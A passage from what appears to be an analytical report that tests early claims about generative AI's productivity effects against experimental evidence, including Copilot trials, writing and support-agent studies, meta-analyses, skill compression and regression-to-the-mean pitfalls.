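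Smith and roon expected the tools to help everyone from students writing their first code to industry experts, while Krugman and Frey worried that costly skills would lose value. There was already some evidence that AI could help mainly weaker workers. In October 2022, *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reported on a system that suggested routes to taxi drivers looking for passengers. Only low-skilled drivers gained, which narrowed the productivity gap between them and high-skilled drivers by 14%. The study gives a reason to forecast that generative AI would also help mainly weaker workers, but it doesn't test that forecast because the system was not generative AI.

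If novices gain 30% and experts 10%, both versions are right about output. Only pay can then distinguish them, and an experiment lasting a few weeks can't measure that. If the best workers gain most, as Timothy Lee expected, the second version is wrong. "Novice" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a new employee or an experienced lawyer writing her first program.

Researchers also have to choose whether to compare workers' output in percentages or amounts. If a novice goes from four reports a day to six and an expert from ten to twelve, the novice gains 50% and the expert 20%, but the expert is still six reports ahead. The table uses percentages because claims about pay usually depend on the ratio of one worker's output to another's.

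The timing claim is the vaguest. Sequoia Capital promised "a wealth of value creation" in the "near-to-medium-term", without an amount or a year. Krugman named the 2030s, but according to Fortune (2023) he also said that "nobody really knows" how large the effect on society would be. Counting one percentage point a year as "large" is therefore a judgement. It is about two-thirds of Goldman Sachs's main estimate, and big enough to stand out from the usual variation in productivity statistics. Krugman's expectation can't be confirmed before 2030, though early gains could disprove it sooner.

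### Which studies count

A study needs a comparison group, which rules out anecdotes about single users and surveys that ask people how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. That is a 67% cut in time, which would confirm the claim about drafting and coding if self-reports counted. But when METR asked how much AI had raised the value of their work, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. Seven people reported at least a tenfold rise on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change.

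The participants should do the job for a living or be close substitutes for people who do, and their tasks should resemble the job. Maier and colleagues found an average effect of 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory studies of programming, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two figures are very uncertain because they come from only three company studies and four open-source ones, and neither differs significantly from zero. Laboratory studies can test a claim about single tasks, such as drafting a memo, but testing the 10% claim requires evidence from ordinary work.

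Researchers should choose the outcome before they see the data. If a tool has no effect and they examine 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Maier and colleagues took one outcome per study and preferred the number of submitted changes over the number of lines of code. The average effect was 0.08 in the studies they rated as having a lower risk of bias and 0.50 in the others, although this difference could be due to chance.

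Even when a claim specifies which outcome to measure, some participants may never produce one. In the Copilot trial, 10 of the 45 programmers with the tool and 15 of the 50 without it did not finish, so the average times describe only those who did.

A study needs to measure quality as well as speed, although one that only times people can still count if the work had to pass a fixed test, as the web servers did. Two pieces of work may differ even when they have the same time limit or the same precise task description. In METR's second trial of AI coding tools, some programmers said that the quality of their code and the number of tests they wrote depended on whether they could use AI.

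The second trial also shows why every result should be reported with the tool tested and the date. METR (2026) had found that tasks took 19% longer with early-2025 tools (interval 2% to 39% longer). From August 2025 it repeated the experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less. In output per hour, the original group's estimate went from 16% less with AI to 22% more.

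Better tools probably explain only part of the change, and METR calls the new data very weak evidence. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true time savings are larger than its estimates because the people and tasks that would have gained most were missing.

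### A paper that MIT disowned

Readers also have to be able to trust the data, which is the hardest thing to check from outside. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *MIT Says It No Longer Stands Behind Student's AI Research Paper*, the paper reported that an AI tool had led to more discoveries at a materials-science laboratory, with mixed effects on the scientists. No journal had published the paper, but researchers were already discussing it widely.

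Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists acknowledged in a footnote to the paper, came to doubt it and took their concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), a statement of 16 May, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the website that hosted the paper to mark it as withdrawn, because the author had not yet done so himself. The statement doesn't name him, but The Decoder did, and reported that he had left MIT. The university kept the review's findings secret, citing student privacy law and its own policy, so outsiders don't know what was wrong with the data.

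The paper's figures therefore do not count for or against any of the five claims. Excluding every paper that has not been peer reviewed would have kept it out, but would also have removed eight of the 14 productivity studies in Maier and colleagues' review, and the newest tools usually appear in such papers first. Data that others can examine, such as the files METR published for both of its trials, offer better protection, as does a similar result from a second team elsewhere.

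### Later tools and generous readings

METR wrote in May 2026 that AI agents can complete some software projects that take days or weeks. That does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about checking generated code, which concerned the ChatGPT of December 2022. It also does not show that Mollick's student saved three hours. A claim about a tool that existed when the claim was made should be tested on that tool or a close relative. A forecast about future tools should be tested on the tools available by its deadline. Sequoia's 10% claim has no deadline, so a weak result refutes it only for the tools tested.

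Vague forecasts pose a different problem, because a reader who knows the outcome can usually find a meaning that fits. The futurist Ray Kurzweil marked 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct. Outside graders marked a smaller share correct and judged slightly more than 10% impossible to decide. *Assessing Kurzweil* still describes him as an acceptable forecaster, but a very poor judge of his own record. Dan Luu, who scored several futurists, gave John Naisbitt no percentage because his predictions were too vague. "Transformative for productivity" is also too vague to score, since it would fit a gain of 20% as easily as one of 200%.

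## Checking the average gain in speed and output

Researchers can test two of the five claims with little more than timing tasks or counting finished work. The first is that knowledge workers gain at least 10% in productivity, and the second is that drafting and coding take between a quarter and half of the usual time. The largest measured gains come from short tasks that researchers set for people they recruited online.

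### Short tasks for online recruits

Peng and colleagues asked their freelancers to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The program only had to read a request as text and return the right text in reply, with an error code if, for example, the file did not exist. It did not have to handle network traffic. The instructions spelled out these rules, and participants could see the twelve tests throughout, so they always knew what was still missing. Programmers without Copilot could still search the web.

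Programmers earned more for finishing faster. One who took the Copilot group's average time earned $80, and one who took the average time of the group without it earned $20. Few salaried programmers have such a strong reason to submit the first code that passes.

Copilot's gain in output per hour was well above Sequoia's 10%, even at the lower end of the interval. The four slowest participants, who each needed more than 300 minutes, all worked without Copilot, but the result held up when they were excluded. It is less clear how far the result applies to other programmers, since most participants lived in India or Pakistan and the median income was under $20,000 a year. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

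In a study published in Science in July 2023, Noy and Zhang found that writing tasks took 40% less time with ChatGPT. The sample size and the spread of completion times imply a 95% interval of very roughly 31% to 51%. But the 40% compares everyone offered ChatGPT with everyone who wasn't. About 80% of those offered it used it, and so did 10–20% of the control group, who had found it on their own. The offer therefore changed whether 60–70% of participants used ChatGPT. If the whole 11-minute saving came from them, they saved an average of 16 to 18 minutes, or about 60–70% of the control group's average of 27. This is the best evidence that drafting can take less than half the time.

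Participants saved that time by hardly editing. A third of the people offered ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unchanged. Those who did edit were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and people who spent longer editing did not get better grades. Graders also scored some raw ChatGPT text, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher. Smith and roon had expected people to improve the machine's draft, but on these tasks any improvement was too small to affect the grades.

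Noy and Zhang later asked participants whether they used ChatGPT in their real jobs. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the people who had received the offer had used it in the past week, against 18% of the control group. After two months, the shares were 42% and 27%. People who keep using a tool presumably find it worthwhile, but this does not show how much time it saves them. Users rated it 3.66 out of 5 at work, compared with 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of the non-users said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

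### A design tool in 2026

A newer tool did not produce a larger gain. In September 2026, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* by Stewart, Anise and colleagues tested Figma Make, which turns typed requests into working designs for apps and websites. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. Fifty product designers and 50 product managers each changed a social media app to match a picture by making a dark version of the screen, adding a "Help and Support" entry to a menu and building a comment panel that opened at a click. Half of each profession could use Figma Make, and the others edited by hand. A moderator timed each participant until the design matched.

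People who finished the tasks took about 15 minutes (27%) less in total with the tool. That total depends heavily on the comment panel, which took longest. With the three tasks weighted equally, the reduction was 20%, with an interval of about 8% to 32%. That is equivalent to 25% more output per hour, with an interval of 8% to 48%.

Product managers saved 35% of their time and designers 17%. The interval for the designers' time saved runs from almost zero to 15 minutes, and in another version of the analysis they saved only three minutes, which could be due to chance. So the trial doesn't show whether the gain reaches 10% for professionals doing their own job.

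The times cover only completed tasks, which probably makes the tool look slower than it was. Figma Make raised the share of managers who finished the comment panel by 38 percentage points. Those extra finishers were probably slow, and without the tool their times would not have counted.

### Programmers in their ordinary jobs

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports experiments that measured programmers' normal work for months. Three companies gave randomly chosen programmers access to GitHub Copilot and counted *pull requests*, finished pieces of code that programmers submit for colleagues to review.

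| Company | Access differed by chance | Programmers | Rise in pull requests (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | 27% (13) |
| Accenture | July to Dec 2023 | 320 | 18% (19) |
| An unnamed electronics manufacturer | Sept to Oct 2023 | 3,054 | 54% (43) |

The table counts everyone in the original experiments. The researchers dropped some of them, such as Microsoft staff who were not software developers, and analysed the remaining 4,867.

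Only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero on its own. To combine the three, the researchers weighted each by its precision:

pooled effect = Σ(effect ÷ SE²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ SE²)

The pooled gain of 26% is a weighted average, with 64% of the weight on Microsoft, 30% on Accenture and 6% on the manufacturer. The manufacturer had the most programmers, but its teams received Copilot only a few weeks apart, so there was little time to detect a difference between them.

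The 26% gain applies to programmers who adopted Copilot because they had access, and many with access did not adopt it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of invited programmers signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%. In all three companies, 30–40% of programmers never tried the tool. If four in ten programmers adopt it and each gains 26%, the department gains about 10% overall.

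The researchers also made a difference-in-differences estimate, the method used in the customer support study. The estimated gain was only 6%, with an interval of about 3% to 10%. However, programmers choose when to start using Copilot, and they could start in a quiet week or at the beginning of a busy project, either of which would distort the comparison. The researchers trust the experimental estimate more, and the lower end of its interval is also about 6%, so the two results do not contradict each other.

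Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. The company had no data on who had used Copilot, so the researchers made cautious assumptions about its use. The estimated effect was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including this experiment lowers the pooled gain to 21%, with an interval of about 2% to 41%.

Nobody recorded hours worked, so the 26% increase is a gain in output per hour only if the programmers worked as long as before. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the code after adoption, which is a good sign for its quality. At Accenture, the share of successful builds (attempts to turn the code into a running program) fell by 17%.

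The freelancers and Microsoft's staff used Copilot within a year of each other, before GPT-4-based assistants were common. The average gain was 126% for the freelancers building a toy web server and 27% for Microsoft's staff in their daily work. Differences in people and measures explain some of that gap, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that chance may also have contributed. Still, anyone who had used the freelance trial to budget for Microsoft would probably have greatly overestimated the gain.

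### Better ideas and higher sales

A worker can also gain by producing better work in the same time. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 791 professionals at the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. One of the researchers was Ethan Mollick, whose student had finished the four-hour project in under an hour.

Participants spent a day in a remote workshop on real problems from their own business units, such as new products or packaging. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair of one commercial and one research specialist, with or without a chat tool that ran on GPT-4. The company promised to show the best proposals to senior managers. Experts rated each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition it came from.

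Compared with a person working alone without AI, ratings were higher by:

- 6.3% for a pair without AI
- 9.6% for one person with AI
- 10.2% for a pair with AI

The standard error on the 9.6% implies an interval of about 4% to 15%, so the true rise could be above or below 10%. Ratings also don't measure the quantity of output. A proposal that scores 8 is not worth twice as much as one that scores 4, and the company may gain nothing from a slightly better proposal that it never turns into a product.

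In a one-day workshop, one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. This does not show that AI doubled productivity, because adding a second person raised the score by only 6.3%. Giving AI to a pair raised its score by a further 0.15 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, but among participants without AI, longer proposals did not score higher.

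Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School during the project, and one of the researchers had worked for the company as a consultant.

A cross-border online retailer measured something closer to what investors care about. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven experiments there between September 2023 and June 2024, with up to 13 million customers in a single test. For five of them they had detailed sales data:

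| What the AI did | What customers got without it | Change in sales | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | +16.3% | 5% to 28% |
| Interpreted searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | +2.9% | 0.1% to 5.7% |
| Added product descriptions | Staff's descriptions, or none | +2.1% | 0.5% to 3.8% |
| Wrote marketing messages | Messages by staff | +1.6% | −5% to 8% |
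| Rewrote titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% | −12% to 3% |

The size of each effect depends heavily on what the AI replaced. The chatbot's 16.3% comes from offering some service instead of none. In another test, customers who used the chatbot and could switch to a human agent spent 11.5% more than those who had only human agents, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. The advert titles may have failed because nobody had adapted the model to advertising, and it left out words that shoppers search for. Only about 40% of the customers in the marketing-message group received AI messages, which probably hid part of any effect.

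The retailer supplied only its own summary figures for the other two uses, help with disputed card payments and live translation of support chats. The success rate in disputes rose by 15%, and customer satisfaction rose by 5.2%.

These results don't measure output per hour, and Fang and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the time savings of individual workers. A 2–3% rise in sales can be worth a lot to a retailer of that size. The researchers estimate that the four uses with positive effects are worth about $5 per customer a year, and they found no rise in returned goods. The retailer's managers had picked the uses that looked most promising, so the results are a poor guide to what AI would do across a whole company. One of the researchers worked for the retailer, and two others consulted for it.

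### Averaging unlike results

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, tried to summarize the early literature in one number. They found 45 papers on work tasks and took 1,161 estimates from the 41 that gave enough information. They converted each estimate to a percentage change from the level without AI, so that five extra lines of code an hour could be compared with one extra point for creativity.

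That scale does not compare gains consistently. If a text's grade rises from 4 to 5 when the lowest possible grade is 1, the gain is 25%. If the lowest grade were 0, the same improvement would raise the grade from 3 to 4, a gain of 33%. The scale also counts a 40% time cut and a 40% rise in output as equal, although doing the same work in 40% less time raises output per hour by about 67%.

Papers also differ in how many estimates they contain, from a handful to dozens. Coupé and Wu therefore preferred a model with several layers:

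estimate = overall average + deviation of the study + deviation of the single result + sampling error

The averaging method allows for similarity among results from the same study, so a paper with fifty results doesn't count as fifty separate papers. The overall average gain was 16.7%, with an interval of about 11% to 22%.

Other methods give a plain mean of 26.2% and a median of 14.7%. Assuming that every study measures the same true effect lowers the average to 1.5%, because it gives nearly all the weight to a few very precise results. That assumption is clearly wrong here, since by Coupé and Wu's measure 99.9% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than sampling error. About 17% of the estimates were zero or negative. The 16.7% average therefore covers many kinds of work and measurement, and is a poor forecast for any particular office.

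Another difficulty is *publication bias*, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results rather than dull ones. Small, imprecise studies only reach statistical significance if their effects are large, so if insignificant results go unpublished, the published estimates will tend to be larger where the standard error is larger. Coupé and Wu fitted a line to that relationship and estimated that a perfectly precise study would find an effect of 7.4%. When they used the square of the standard error instead, as is usual once a first test has found an effect, they got 16.7% again. They favour the higher figure, but whether the estimated average exceeds 10% depends on this choice.

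Twenty of the papers in the same review gave a percentage gain in their abstract. Those gains averaged about 33%, twice the pooled estimate, so the headline figures are misleading. Measures of quantity rose by about 22.5% and measures of quality by about 8%, though the difference between these two gains could be due to chance.

Coupé and Wu also compared randomised experiments with *quasi-experiments*, which use events such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in place of random assignment. The statistical association between AI use and productivity was stronger in the randomised experiments, but the productivity gains in the two kinds of study differed by only about one percentage point.

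### Why short, self-contained tasks gain most

The earlier formula for the time a task takes with AI, t = p + c + f × h, explains much of the pattern. In a typical online experiment, writing the request (p) and checking the draft (c) take little time, and few drafts fail (f). Noy and Zhang's participants could paste in the assignment unchanged, nobody checked their facts, and one answer was usually good enough. Twelve automatic tests did most of the checking for Peng's freelancers.

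A memo that takes 27 minutes by hand would take 8 minutes with a chatbot, a cut of 70%, if the request takes 3 minutes, checking takes 5 and every draft is usable. If the memo is for a particular client, the writer might need 8 minutes to explain the client's history to the chatbot and 10 to check the figures. If one draft in ten is also useless and has to be rewritten by hand, that adds an average of 2.7 minutes. The total is then 20.7 minutes, a cut of only 23%. The saving is smaller because the work around the writing has grown, though the model is no worse at writing.

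Noy and Zhang had expected smaller savings in real work for this reason. Non-users complained that ChatGPT lacked information about their customers, which fits that explanation. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) also ties the gains to how well the tool fits the purpose and to users' ability to judge its output.

Incentives have the same effect. The online participants earned more for fast or highly graded work and had no boss to impress and no colleague who would have to maintain the code. Office workers who want to show effort or keep a personal style have less reason to accept a ready-made draft. Workers also have to remember that the tool exists, as Microsoft's first two weeks showed.

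How short a task is doesn't seem to matter much by itself. In the Figma trial, people saved 32% of their time on the comment panel, which took longest by hand, but only 4.5% on the dark version of the screen, a saving that could be chance. But the comment panel was just as self-contained as the other tasks, and participants had a picture of the finished result. A designer at work usually has to find out first what the client wants.

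### The main studies side by side

The table orders the studies from artificial tasks to everyday work. Brackets show 95% intervals, some calculated from the published standard errors. The table omits Microsoft's trial of 365 Copilot because the trial did not measure output.

| Study | Tool and date | Work | Change in output per hour, or nearest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | One toy web server | +126% (27% to 809%) |
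| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT, early 2023 | One short text | +67% (roughly 45% to 104%) |
| Stewart and colleagues | Figma Make, 2026 | Three edits to an app | +25% (8% to 48%) |
| Management consultants | GPT-4, 2023 | 18 set tasks that imitate consulting | +12% to +25%, depending on the measure |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | GPT-4, 2024 | One day on real product problems | Quality +9.6% (4% to 15%); speed not compared here |
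| METR's programmers | Cursor, early 2025 | Real tasks on their own projects | −16% (−28% to −2%) |
| *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | Daily programming | +26% (6% to 46%), per week |
| Customer support agents | Assistant on GPT-3, 2020–21 | Daily support chats | +15% |
| Fang and colleagues | Retailer's AI tools, 2023–24 | Live online shop | Sales −4.5% to +16.3% |

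Sequoia's 10% held up as a minimum for the average gain on tasks that suit the tool, although it had no calculation behind it. Every experiment that timed people on set tasks found an average gain above 10%, and for the web server and the short texts the whole interval is above 10%. Support agents and company programmers also gained more than 10% on average in their daily work.

A 10% gain was not the minimum for knowledge workers in general. The programmers who used Cursor on their own projects produced less per hour, the interval for the gain in daily programming starts at 6%, and professional designers may have gained almost nothing. Under the stricter test, which requires the whole interval to be above 10% in most occupations, the claim remains undecided.

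The evidence for the fourfold gain is much weaker. No study in the table found an average gain that large, and only the freelance trial's interval, which is very wide, extends that far. Halving the time looks realistic for short, generic texts. For daily programming with the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, the 26% gain is equivalent to a time cut of about 21%, and the upper end of its interval to a cut of 32%.

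## Checking who gains: novices, experts and skill compression

An average gain of 15% or 26% could mean that everyone gains, that the most talented pull ahead or that weaker workers catch up, and early forecasters disagreed about which would happen. Researchers must sort workers by skill before the tool arrives and estimate the gain for each group to tell these apart, but several studies have trouble with the sorting.

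### Support agents from their first month to their second year

The fullest evidence comes from customer support agents who used an assistant built on GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses. Half of the questions were about payroll, taxes or account access. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of it working out what was wrong. The assistant suggested replies and links to relevant pages of the company's documentation.

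Agents could use the assistant only after a three-hour online class. Only two people taught the class, so access spread gradually, from about 5% of a typical team in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021. Managers sent teammates to different classes to avoid disrupting the service, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents with and without the assistant who did the same job in the same office.

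Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked each agent against co-workers on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction, and averaged the rankings over three months. The bottom fifth gained 36%, or 0.5 solved problems an hour, which implies that they had been solving about 1.4 an hour. The top fifth gained nothing overall. They handled slightly more chats per hour but solved a slightly smaller share of them, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. In the 2025 journal version, the researchers report small gains in speed and small declines in quality for the best and most experienced agents.

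In the 2023 working paper on the same study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14% among 5,179 agents, and 34% for novices and low-skilled agents. In the final version, the gain for less skilled and less experienced agents was about 30%.

The gains depended on experience as much as on skill. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour with the assistant, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing, even after the researchers adjusted for skill. New agents started at about 1.8 solved problems an hour. They reached 2.5 in two months with the assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it, and by the fifth month with it they were solving more than 3.

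Agents followed only 38% of the suggestions on average. Those who followed the fewest in their first month with the tool gained about 10%, and those who followed the most gained close to 25%. Agents who took to the tool quickly may have been improving faster anyway, which could account for some of that difference.

The assistant sometimes crashed, so the researchers could test whether agents had learned anything from it. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer overloaded the system during a test, and for a while almost no chats received suggestions. During such outages, agents who had been using the assistant still finished their chats 15–25% faster than before they got it. They had hardly any advantage in an outage after one month of use, but a clear one after three months. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely kept the gain.

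This is decent evidence of learning, though not precise. Outages were rare, and the company's records of individual chats include the length but not whether the agent solved the problem. Oddly, the time saved was larger during outages than in normal operation, when it was 10–15%. Chats during outages may have been easier, or the difference may be noise.

### Why weaker workers gain more

The assistant's developers trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers, so it probably passed on some of what strong agents do. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the similarity of agents' messages on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity between strong and weak agents' messages was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. That increase closed about half the gap to 0.67, the similarity between one agent's own messages from different months. Weaker agents changed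 their writing more than strong ones, who had little to learn from suggestions modelled on people like themselves.

The tool also helped most where an agent lacked practice. Chats became 15% shorter on topics the agent had rarely handled, compared with 10% on the topics the agent handled most often. Even a novice knows how to reset a password, so a good suggestion saves little time there, but it saves more on a question about deducting child support from an employee's wages.

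Gaps can also narrow without anyone learning anything. Suppose a worker's own draft deserves a grade *w*, and the AI's draft deserves *a*. A worker who always submits the better of the two gains:

gain = max(a − w, 0)

If the AI writes at 5 on a seven-point scale, someone who writes at 3 can gain two points by using its draft. Someone who writes at 6 gains nothing, and loses a point if she submits the draft anyway because it is good enough. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, writers often submitted ChatGPT's text unchanged, and their grades also moved closer together. Top support agents followed AI suggestions about as often as weaker colleagues did, although the top agents' quality slipped. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, describes an experiment in which stronger creative writers produced worse work when they used AI drafts heavily,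 because they stayed too close to the draft.

Some narrowing of the skill gap comes only from the grading scale. A writer who already scores 6.5 out of 7 can gain at most half a point, however much her text improves. This limit can't explain the zero gain among top support agents, because an agent who solves three problems an hour could still solve four.

### How one noisy score produces false compression

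Suppose a firm has 200 support agents who are all equally good. Each solves 2.0 problems an hour on average, but luck with customers adds or subtracts 0.4 each month. In June, half score 1.6 and half score 2.4, and the manager labels the first group weak and the second strong. On 1 July the firm gives an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of each group, and the tool raises each user's output by 0.2. Luck starts afresh in July, so the June labels don't predict July output.

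| June label | June score | July score without the tool | July score with the tool | Change for tool users since June | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.6 (+38%) | +0.2 |
| Strong | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 (−8%) | +0.2 |

Every agent gained the same amount from AI, but a manager who looks only at tool users concludes that it greatly improved the weak agents and harmed the strong ones. The agents who seemed weak or strong had just had an unusually bad or good June, and their results then moved back toward their usual levels, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

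The manager can use the control group to find the error only by sorting it in the same way. "Weak" agents without the tool went from 1.6 to 2.0, so the tool added only 0.2 of the 0.6 gain among "weak" agents who had it. Comparing the "weak" tool users with all agents who lacked the tool leaves the false +0.6 and −0.2 in place, because that mixed group averaged 2.0 in both months and subtracting its change removes nothing.

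Real workers do differ in skill, so only part of a score is luck. The expected score in the next period is:

next score = average + r × (score − average)

Here *r* is the share of the variation between people that reflects lasting differences. It is 0 in the example and would be 1 if scores contained no luck.

The support study is reasonably well protected against regression to the mean. Its skill index combines three measures over three months, which averages out some of the luck. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also plotted solved problems per hour for the top, middle and bottom thirds of agents. All three kept rising after the assistant arrived, whereas regression to the mean would have pulled the top third down. The result for new agents is safer still, because luck doesn't determine how long an agent has been in the job.

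### The same check on Alibaba's experiment

*Generative AI in Action*, the report on Alibaba's experiment, has a more dramatic result but weaker safeguards. The experiment covered 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, a randomly chosen group of them could use an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models. Customers rated chats from 1 to 5, and the researchers sorted agents into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the experiment.

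| Fifth, by earlier rating | Share of chats with AI text | Treated agents' average rating, before → during | Estimated effect of access on rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39% | 2.18 → 2.98 | +0.81 |
| Second | 25% | 2.88 → 3.15 | +0.19 |
| Middle | 22% | 3.27 → 3.41 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18% | 3.64 → 3.67 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Highest | 18% | 4.01 → 3.85 | −0.28 |

Overall, access raised ratings by 0.04 points. That estimate is sound because access was assigned at random. The estimates for each fifth of agents are less reliable. The regression behind them subtracts one daily trend common to all agents and lists no separate trend for each fifth, so it works only if the five groups would have followed the same trend without the tool. Regression to the mean makes that unlikely. The estimate for the lowest fifth, +0.81, is almost identical to the treated agents' own change, +0.80.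 The paper does not discuss the problem.

A simple calculation gives its approximate size. Before the experiment, customers left about 217,000 ratings, or 37 per agent. Single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8, so an agent's average was typically off by about 1.8 ÷ √37, or 0.3 points. Judging by the gap between the top and bottom fifths, agents' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.65. That puts *r* at about 0.8, so a fifth of each group's distance from the average would disappear by itself. The lowest fifth would gain about 0.2 points and the highest would lose about 0.16, which matches its actual loss.

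The lowest fifth gained much more than 0.2, so luck may not explain all of its improvement. But the calculation probably understates the effect of luck, because agents with few ratings have the least reliable averages and so end up in the extreme groups more often.

The size of the effects is another reason for doubt. Top agents used the AI's text in only 18% of their chats. If that text lowered their average rating by 0.28, each of those chats would have to lose about 1.5 points out of 5 because of a couple of suggested lines near the start. The researchers explain the drop by saying that top agents who used the assistant switched away to other customers more often, replied more slowly, and had more customers come back within ten minutes. Those differences could also partly be regression to the mean, since agents who switch away less tend to get better ratings and so land in the top fifth.

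The results for speed are more believable, because the researchers did not sort agents by speed. Agents in every fifth identified the customer's problem faster, by 4% to 11%. Whole chats became about 6% shorter in the lowest fifth and did not change significantly in the highest. This narrowing is modest, but it is in the same direction as in the American support study.

### Sorting people by education

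Education is a safer way to sort people because a diploma doesn't depend on one lucky month. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 for an online experiment between September and November 2025. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss, analysed several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The experiment compared two groups with different levels of education. One group had finished at most the first half of a degree or other course after secondary school, and many had never started one. The other group had got further.

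Access to an assistant built on GPT-4.1 was randomly assigned. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.83 in the more educated one. The more educated group led by 0.55 standard deviations without AI but only 0.14 with it, so the tool closed three-quarters of the gap. Scores still varied among people with AI, which is evidence against a ceiling effect as the explanation for the smaller gap.

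The chat records show that people in both groups got a lot of help from the assistant, but some of the gap remained because the more educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised the work better. The task also suited the tool, since everything a participant needed was on the screen and the answer was a piece of writing. A reply to a real boss would depend on knowledge of the firm, which the researchers deliberately left out so that they could compare people from very different backgrounds.

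Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked participants to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details. People who had used AI did no worse than the others. Among the less educated, AI users did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, but they still trailed the more educated by 0.20. The follow-up came immediately after the task, so it did not test what participants remembered later.

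### Novices on unfamiliar work

Smith and roon thought Copilot would help people with little experience write unfamiliar programs. Two trials test something close to that. *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, studied 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools.

Some apprentices received a ChatGPT Pro account at random, while the rest worked without the internet, as in their exams. After a warm-up, they all did one task from the curriculum and two that required skills from more advanced software or network engineering jobs.

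On the two advanced tasks, apprentices with ChatGPT scored 26 to 31 percentage points higher than those without, roughly double their score. On the curriculum task the gain was larger, up to 44 points. Part of the effect came from apprentices who handed in an answer when they would otherwise have left the task blank. Apprentices with ChatGPT also did no worse than the control group on comprehension questions they answered without AI after each task. The comparison with no internet probably overstates ChatGPT's benefit, since a junior technician at work could at least search the web.

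In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave data science tasks to consultants at BCG, a management consulting firm. Most of the consultants had never written code. Some received GPT-4 and a short course in using it, while the control group received a course on Stack Overflow and similar websites. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not solve them alone. Consultants with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Those who already knew some coding matched BCG's own data scientists, who worked without AI, on coding and statistics, but remained far behind them on prediction.

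The gains did not last when the consultants answered technical questions afterwards without ChatGPT, as those who had used it did no better than the others. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, and they overestimated its abilities. The trial had 986 consultants, but the abstract counts 573, and 487 submitted work on these tasks. If weaker consultants gave up more often in one group than in the other, the comparison of scores would be biased. The researchers included BCG and OpenAI employees.

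Only the support agents seem to have learned something, perhaps because they had months of practice on similar problems, while the consultants had 90 minutes per task. Prior experience may matter too. Brosch and colleagues report that in a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, AI improved junior lawyers' work the most while they were using it, but only senior lawyers did better without it afterwards.

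### Small businesses in Kenya

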